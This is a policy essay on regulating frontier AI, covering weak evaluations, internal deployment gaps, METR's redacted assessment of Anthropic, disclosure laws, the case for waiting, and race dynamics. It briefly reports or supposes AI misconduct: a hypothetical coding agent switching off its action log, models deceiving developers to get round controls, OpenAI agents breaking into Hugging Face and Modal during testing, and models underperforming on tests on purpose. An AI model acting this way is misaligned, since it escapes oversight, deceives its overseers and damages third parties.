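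These examples show that regulators can make rules about a mechanism without understanding it. But in both cases they had a test whose results carried over to ordinary use. An inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped it to well above its working pressure, and a boiler that held was fairly likely to hold on the river. The lithium tested in a clinical trial is the same substance that pharmacies dispense. For frontier models, the link between test results and ordinary use is weak, for the reasons already given, and political will cannot strengthen it.

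Evaluations provide better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model gives detailed and correct help with making a weapon during a test, it has that ability, and no theory of neural networks is needed to show it. A model that gives no such help may still be able to under other conditions. Lawmakers could therefore already require safeguards when an evaluation finds a dangerous ability, but they can't use present evaluations to certify that a model is safe. Whether they should act on this one-sided evidence or wait for better evidence is a separate question.

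The other reply is that the duties can fall on companies and their processes, much as they do for aircraft software. This is largely what California did with SB 53, which also gives public bodies the means to check developers' claims. Ziosi presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Duties such as keeping records, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and securing model parameters against theft make sense whatever researchers learn about how models work.

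Regulating companies rather than individual models also makes it easier to define when rules apply. Revenue and research spending are much easier to measure than danger, and a company's past revenue doesn't change when training methods become more efficient. The three state laws already use revenue alongside computation. SB 27 would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Once a company qualifies, the rules can also cover its smaller models. However, they could miss a small firm with an efficient method, or a group that modifies somebody else's published model, that produces something dangerous while spending very little.

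Auditing companies against their own procedures postpones the problem of setting a pass mark. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the results and followed its procedure. But to judge whether the procedure is good enough, the auditor needs to know what the results imply about danger in use, and the science for that is still missing. Ziosi acknowledges this in calling for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until that happens, a developer with careful procedures and inadequate tests can comply in full.

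## What developers know and governments do not

Developers know more about frontier models than anyone else. They hold the training records and internal test results, and they use new models internally before releasing them. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. It slows regulation because legislators can't write rules about abilities they haven't heard of, and regulators can't punish violations they don't know about.

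Suppose that an AI agent writing code for a large Californian developer switches off the log that records its actions, and an engineer notices. If the engineer turns the log back on without reporting it, there is no record of the event. If the engineer reports it, the company has to decide whether it was a critical safety incident. SB 53's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the company decides the event doesn't meet this definition, it may mention the event briefly in its next quarterly summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or leave it out. The office doesn't receive the log, so it can't check the company's judgement.

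### Models that stay inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system does real work there, such as writing code or analysing experiments. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, with or without the company's consent. None of this happens with an internal model, which may well be riskier because companies often give their own staff versions that comply with any request. They may also let an internal model change code on company servers, start training runs and direct other models.

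Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules treat models used inside the companies that develop them: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. They found that it is often unclear whether the rules apply. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply when a model is placed on the market. A passage in the Act's preamble treats a model as marketed once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. This probably covers most internal models, but the reading is untested. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines the word. The federal bill would enforce its duties by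 banning the release of models, which would not affect a company that doesn't plan to release one.

The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it further on company code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model could do much more. If the company had judged each change to be minor, it would not have to disclose anything new until the quarterly summary. The EU's code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material.

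Their third finding concerns verification. An agency with the power to demand documents still has to know which model to ask about. California has no register of developers. New York requires large developers to register every two years, but its register lists companies, not their internal models. In the EU, developers must submit a detailed report with test results when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety process.

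Kwon and Casper add that regulators may not even know which companies to question. This seems a smaller problem, since few companies can afford to train frontier models and their names are well known. Internal use also occasionally leaves evidence outside the company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so Hugging Face could have noticed. But a government that relies on such evidence learns only about failures, after the damage is done.

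### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside account of internal use so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included figures on each stage of training, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

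METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On the main measure, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

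When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high an estimate of the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this guess was substantially uncertain.

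Anyone who could see only the released models might have missed the change. Mowshowitz points out that those models' scores fit steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos. The scores of unreleased models rule out that pattern.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks. A legislator deciding how urgently to act would especially want to see that analysis, because bottlenecks could stop the acceleration. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,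 so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had already discussed the speed-up. METR compared the public version with a private one, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

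The published sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have assumed a number well below 2. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

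METR had learned much less from Anthropic's previous report, in February. As METR noted at the time, that report relied substantially on internal evidence that it only summarised. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Six months later, with access to the data, METR could estimate the acceleration itself rather than only criticise the company's argument.

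### Keeping secrets from rivals and from regulators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for confidentiality: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Anthropic therefore gives METR access like an employee's and lets it publish reasoned conclusions. This secrecy serves the public interest as well as the company's commercial interest, because an account of how a company doubled the pace of its research would help other companies do the same and worsen the problem METR was investigating.

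This justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it from public bodies. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but does not rule out showing it privately to a committee.

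A Commons committee can demand documents but can do little to punish a refusal. American bodies have stronger powers. The journalist Kelsey Piper has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and in October Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded testimony from the company's executives. Investigations like these can force companies to disclose a great deal, but they begin once someone suspects a problem.

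Regulators of other dangerous industries routinely get information. Kwon and Casper cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives trial protocols and results before and during testing. These agencies also keep secrets. When a drug company tells the FDA how it makes a product, the FDA doesn't publish the process, and a federal employee who leaks a trade secret commits a crime. The company can ask for confidentiality, but it can't choose what the reviewers read, whereas Anthropic could choose what to show METR.

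Legal access to information isn't always enough, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. While developing the aircraft, Boeing extended an automatic flight-control system to work at low speeds. The agency had the power to demand this information, but the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change, so they didn't know to ask about it. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

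### The offices that would receive the findings

An agency also needs people who can understand what a developer sends it. The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

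| Office | Resources | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI | $10 million a year | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| UK: AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Set up without statutory powers; tests models by agreement |
| EU: AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, in all roles | Can demand documents and access to models; the Commission can restrict sales and impose fines |

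The UK AI Security Institute's website mentions over 30 technical staff, but the figure is undated and may come from the institute's early days. The EU's staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, and only some of them work on frontier models. The EU has stronger powers than Britain or the United States. Britain has far more money for testing than the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

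Developers spend far more than CAISSI. California's proposed SB 27 would start to apply at $1 billion a year of research spending, which is 100 times CAISSI's budget. The ordinary US civil-service pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each enough to fund CAISSI for ten years, though Meta disputed how widely it had made such offers. An agency can spend less than a developer because checking a result costs less than producing it, but it still needs some people who could have produced the result.

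CAISI has had trouble with leadership as well as money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the centre has had no permanent head since. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. However, the website of NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

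Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence, which it needs, and perhaps money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, though it seems to have tested the model days earlier. The same month, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

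### What the US government keeps from the public

The US administration has also kept its own rules for testing models secret. By the deadline of 1 August 2026, it had finished a voluntary framework for examining frontier models before their release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said these pages had revealed the framework only "very partly".

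The government then refused to release the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Its letter of 30 October withholds all 60 pages of the 30 records it covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record is the seven-page framework itself, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other statutes, and privileged internal papers.

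Some secrecy may be reasonable. Companies could prepare for a test if they knew what was in it, and a list of the abilities officials fear most might interest an attacker. But Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority, and it is hard to see how those would help an attacker. The exemptions don't bind Congress, which can demand the documents. State legislators have no such power, so they are writing frontier laws without knowing what the federal government already tests for.

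### Whether the disclosure laws work

Current laws try to narrow this gap through published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, all of which leave developers with a good deal of control. Under SB 53, for example, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

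SB 53 also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and to provide monthly updates on the investigation. Kwon and Casper note that this protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They also note that the RAISE Act has no equivalent. An engineer who noticed a missing log while working on an ordinary product might not qualify. A whistleblower must also recognise that something matters to a regulator and then risk their career to report it.

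There is little evidence yet on results. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and two episodes suggest that it misses things. The EU's rules required a report of the Hugging Face break-in, but California considered it below its reporting threshold. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it was METR, at Anthropic's invitation, that noticed how much Anthropic's public risk report had left out. Publishing the report was still useful because METR could compare it with the private version. Illinois will require such comparisons from 2028, when auditors there begin to see unredacted documents.

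Aviation offers a more encouraging precedent for incident reports. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Investigators therefore hear about many errors that harmed nobody. SB 53's definition of an incident mostly requires injury, death or a catastrophic risk that has already come about, so developers can lawfully keep most near misses to themselves.

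From 2027, California must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the incident and whistleblower reports it receives. These will be the first official figures on how often developers file reports. A low number will be hard to interpret, because the state has no independent count of incidents to compare it with.

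## Whether law should wait for better evidence

Some of the delay in regulating AI may be good judgement, since a legislature that doesn't yet know how dangerous frontier models are has some reason to wait. Critics of the delay assume, perhaps wrongly, that earlier laws would have been better.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma." AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but it concerns how sure lawmakers should be that a risk is real before they restrict anyone.

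In 2024, California debated whether to regulate AI before better evidence was available. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Governor Newsom's statement, when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". It also quotes a letter to Newsom from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The publication Transformer noted a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" around that time, many of them from people who opposed the bill.

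### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the general case for waiting long before ChatGPT. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argues that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise. He would require anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance to make "a compelling case" that it will do serious harm.

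Thierer's best example is the internet. Until 1989 the US government prohibited its commercial use, and in 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that sending commercial email over the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal. People gave up huge benefits because of the ban, but hardly anyone noticed, because nobody could miss online shops that didn't exist yet. Thierer concludes that people underrate what they lose through precaution. However, the loss became visible once the government lifted the ban, and the world recovered. Learning by trial and error is a good policy as long as people can recover from the errors, and the two sides disagree about whether they could with frontier AI.

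*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to build products, and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Electric power had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If most of the risk arises when people deploy AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, slow deployment gives lawmakers time to see what goes wrong.

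Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing goals that nobody intended, in the same class. The true risk may be zero, and research could show this. But the comparison favours waiting largely because the astronomers could expect their measurements years before 2032. With AI, nobody knows whether the evidence would arrive before the disaster.

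Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think confining powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, since one leak or flaw could then affect everybody. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit and absorb harm wherever it comes from. For instance, DNA synthesis laboratories can screen orders, and hospitals can fix their software. Such measures help even if AI turns out to add little danger. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, none of this is an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

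### Early rules that missed their target

Several early rules support the case for waiting. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, discussed two of them in *A Moving Target* in July 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He writes that general-purpose models made the EU AI Act's rules on uses outdated, and that inference-time scaling then did the same to the compute thresholds legislators had added.

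His other example is SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Leicht thought the frontier models of 2025 would already have been hard to classify under the bill. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models supports his view.

But what happened next in California does not support the case for waiting. The state took another year, commissioned a report from experts, and then passed SB 53 with the same threshold of 10²⁶. The threshold would have been easier to correct under SB 1047, the earlier bill that was vetoed. That bill would have let a state agency reset it from January 2027, whereas SB 53 leaves that to the legislature.

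An older case shows how long it can take to correct a mistaken policy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, recall that the US government tried to keep encryption software out of criminals' hands. It restricted exports, proposed that every product give the authorities a way in, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and policy changes eventually undid most of this, but the export controls stayed tight until about 2000. Encryption now protects online banking and most other business on the internet.

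Leicht doesn't think anyone knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. He still opposed the moratorium, because lawmakers might need to act at short notice and because smaller measures, such as requiring more transparency, would be useful.

### The case for acting early

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample, so a high standard of proof will lead governments to systematically neglect some risks.

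Part of the bias comes from companies' choices about what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Industry also does or funds much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main AI conferences.

Rare disasters are another problem, because they leave no evidence until they happen. The shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without disaster before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think that this record made engineers take warnings less seriously. The chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate per flight, so nine successes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28% with 95% confidence. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence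 of safety, especially when the models keep changing.

Some evidence won't exist unless the law requires it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent in court may later obtain the documents. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981, as a case the company lost partly because of its internal discussion of a risk. A company with no duty to document hazards therefore has a reason not to examine them closely. This undermines the case for waiting, because more time won't produce records that companies prefer not to keep.

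Casper and colleagues also see a pattern in calls for more evidence. They print three such calls without names and ask the reader to guess who made them. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from the 2024 letter about SB 1047, and one is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The three are strikingly similar, but someone who was right that the evidence was thin would use much the same words. The history of tobacco gives us good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but little reason to assume that the demand is mistaken.

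Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers do their work, more like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because the less a government understands, the more it needs the information those rules provide.

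### A worked example

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule against a single catastrophic risk. The rule would prevent a loss of 100 units if the risk is real, and waste 10 units in money and lost innovation if it isn't. The legislature thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the risk is real. It can pass the rule now, or wait for evidence and pass it then. A later rule would still prevent the loss unless the harm comes first, which has probability q if the risk is real.

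The expected loss from acting early is 0.8 × 10 = 8 units, and the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × q × 100 = 20q. The legislature should therefore act if q is above 0.4 and wait if it is below. Two people can agree on how likely the risk is, how bad it would be and what the rule costs, and still disagree about waiting because they expect the evidence at different times.

The result also depends on how long a mistaken rule stays in force. It might waste only 5 units if lawmakers repeal it quickly, but it may waste 20 if they never do and companies keep paying.

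| Waste if the risk is unreal | Expected cost of acting early | Acting early is cheaper if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (quick repeal) | 4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 20 (no repeal) | 16 | 0.8 |

This is why the encryption controls matter to the argument, and why a law that expires unless lawmakers renew it is easier to justify on weak evidence. A badly aimed rule also weakens the case for acting early. If it prevents only half the loss that would occur before the evidence arrives, acting costs 8 + 10q, which is less than the cost of waiting only when q is above 0.8.

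So far the example assumes that the legislature passes its rule as soon as the evidence comes in, but real legislatures take longer. Suppose that the harm, if the risk is real, is equally likely to come in any month of the next ten years, and that convincing evidence appears after two years. A government that then needs 44 months, as the EU did between ChatGPT's release and enforcement, leaves 68 of the 120 months uncovered. That makes q about 0.57 and the cost of waiting about 11. A government that needs 12 months, roughly what SB 53 took from introduction to entry into force, has a q of 0.3 and should wait. Regulatory lag is therefore a reason to start early, and waiting for evidence is sensible for governments that can act quickly once they have it.

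The probability of the risk also matters. Somebody who puts it at 0.05 would wait whatever the value of q, since the expected loss would be at most 5 from waiting and 9.5 from acting. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates altogether. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. But there is no record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of them, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should set policy by putting guesses into a formula. The example still helps show what people disagree about, and a legislature that refuses to estimate the risk must still choose between acting and waiting.

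### Rules that produce evidence

Lawmakers can also try to get the evidence sooner. Suppose that reporting and testing duties cost 1 unit whether or not the risk is real, and lower q from 0.5 to 0.3. The expected cost is then 1 + 6 = 7, less than acting at once (8) or simply waiting (10).

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors took roughly this position in 2024. They wanted highly restrictive policies to meet a high standard of evidence, and governments to help improve the evidence in the meantime. They asked for research on marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also asked for an advance plan of which policies would suit which conditions. Casper and colleagues found these goals too vague to hold anyone to, and noted that five authors had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The article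 was later updated to note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

Casper and colleagues offer a more concrete list of 15 objectives, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States had fully adopted one, a government testing institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted a rule letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

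California moved in this direction after the veto. Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes for advice, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It recommended public disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, much of which SB 53 then enacted. The report also rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

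The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour "evidence-seeking policies", and they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, argues for building government capacity now to keep more choices open later. The camps still disagree about restrictions, such as whether a government may block a model's release before the model has hurt anyone.

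An if-then law is meant to settle that disagreement in advance. Legislators pass a restriction now that takes effect only if a measurable condition is met, which would shorten the delay between the evidence and the rule. Leicht thinks the idea works better in theory than in practice. A vague condition, such as a panel's judgement, leaves companies unsure of their obligations, while a precise one, such as a test score, gives developers a reason to make their models underperform on purpose. His objection would lose force if the tests improved, but at present they are weak.

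### How the arguments have held up

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast was doing well a year after they made it. In May 2026 they could point to average economic growth and unemployment below 5%, and the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted this part of their case. But Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption may therefore keep q low for economic disruption but do little to lower it for cyberattacks. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, also points out that a slow start doesn't prove much about what comes later.

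Recent events fit less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that risk arises mainly from deployment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) also lists a breach at Modal, another technology company. Experts quoted in Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* (2026) blamed poor human oversight and misunderstood instructions. If the experts are right, ordinary engineering precautions of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have prevented the break-ins, but the developer would have had to take them before any customer used the models.

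Efforts to build resilience also lag. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that government investment in it has been underwhelming, and that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and audits. They argue that restricting the best models gains a few months at most, because models with published weights soon catch up. That makes preparation urgent, and a country that neither restricts models nor prepares for them has no protection from either policy.

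Thierer's argument assumes that companies remain free to experiment while lawmakers wait. But in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, although no frontier statute set out when it could do so. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to this escalation, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) finds mixed evidence that the EU's technology rules have harmed innovation, and more consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. Thierer's answer is a light national framework. In testimony to Congress he warned that paperwork favours companies with the resources to get through it. He has not softened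 since the summer's incidents. In September he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill to ban superintelligence as "AI Authoritarianism" (2026).

Events have supported Casper and colleagues' account of the evidence more than their confidence in process rules. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Until OpenAI connected the attack to its own models, it was evidence of hacking, but nobody could learn anything about AI from it. This supports requiring developers to report such incidents.

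It is hard to write a rule that catches the right events. Casper and colleagues defended compute thresholds for process rules because, they argued, the worst likely error was some unnecessary paperwork. They gave little weight to the opposite error, which California made, of setting a threshold that misses frontier models and so produces no evidence about them. The EU's broader duty also has gaps. Herbosch cites two incidents that came to light only later, one involving RubyGems in May 2026 and one at an Australian government health portal in June, as signs of how much could go unreported.

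Even good evidence lowers q only if lawmakers act on it. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, while governments were mostly debating, drafting and waiting. If reporting duties cost 1 unit and q stays at 0.5 because nobody responds to the reports, the total is 11, slightly worse than having no duties.

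## How competition between companies and countries rewards speed

A developer that finds a danger in its own model can act without waiting for a law, by testing for longer, limiting who may use the model, or holding it back. Each of these costs the developer money, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products. Economists use the word "externality" for a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, such as factory smoke. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to deal with the damage, though it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

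Courts can make the developer pay some of the cost by awarding damages. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and its shareholders lose at most what they invested. After a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, the victims would bear most of the loss whatever a court decided. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore take more risk than the public would choose.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to people who aren't investors, and wants a second prospectus for the public. The filing focuses on investors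 because securities law requires companies to disclose what could reduce the value of an investment. Harm to other people matters for that purpose mainly if it leads to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

### Why both companies ship early

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a similar model. Each can test it for three months or ship it immediately. The table shows their profits in arbitrary units, with company A's first.

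| | B tests | B ships at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A ships at once | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B tests, A earns 14 by shipping and 10 by testing. If B ships, A earns 7 by shipping and 4 by testing. A earns more by shipping either way, and so does B, so both ship and earn 7 each. If a rule had made both test, each would have earned 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to the public. If each untested model also does 5 units of harm to other people, society ends up with 14 − 10 = 4 units, compared with 20 if both had tested.

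A law can change this choice by penalizing companies that ship early. A company gains 4 units by shipping early if its rival tests and 3 if the rival doesn't, so an expected penalty above 4 makes testing the better choice in both cases. If the regulator catches only one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 20.

The companies might also both keep testing without a law, because they release models repeatedly and each could test on condition that the other does. If both test, each earns 10 on every release. If A stops testing, it earns 14 on that release, but B then stops too and both earn 7 on every later release. The bargain therefore holds if each company values the next release at least four sevenths (about 57%) as much as the present one.

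An agreement between AI companies to test their systems before release is fragile in practice. Each company has to know whether the others really tested, and outsiders can seldom check. The more companies there are, the harder the agreement is to keep. It fails altogether if people expect one release to decide the race, for instance because the winner's AI would improve itself too fast for anyone to catch up. There would then be no later chance to punish a company that cheated.

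Common rules take a long time to pass even when both companies want one, because each company would prefer a rule that binds only its rival and fears a rule that binds only itself, which would leave it with 4. Companies that agree that a rule is needed can therefore fight for years over its threshold, its exemptions and whether foreign rivals will obey it.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extended this reasoning to any number of competitors. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

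A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The number µ determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, the teams differ so much in skill that giving up a little safety seldom changes who wins.

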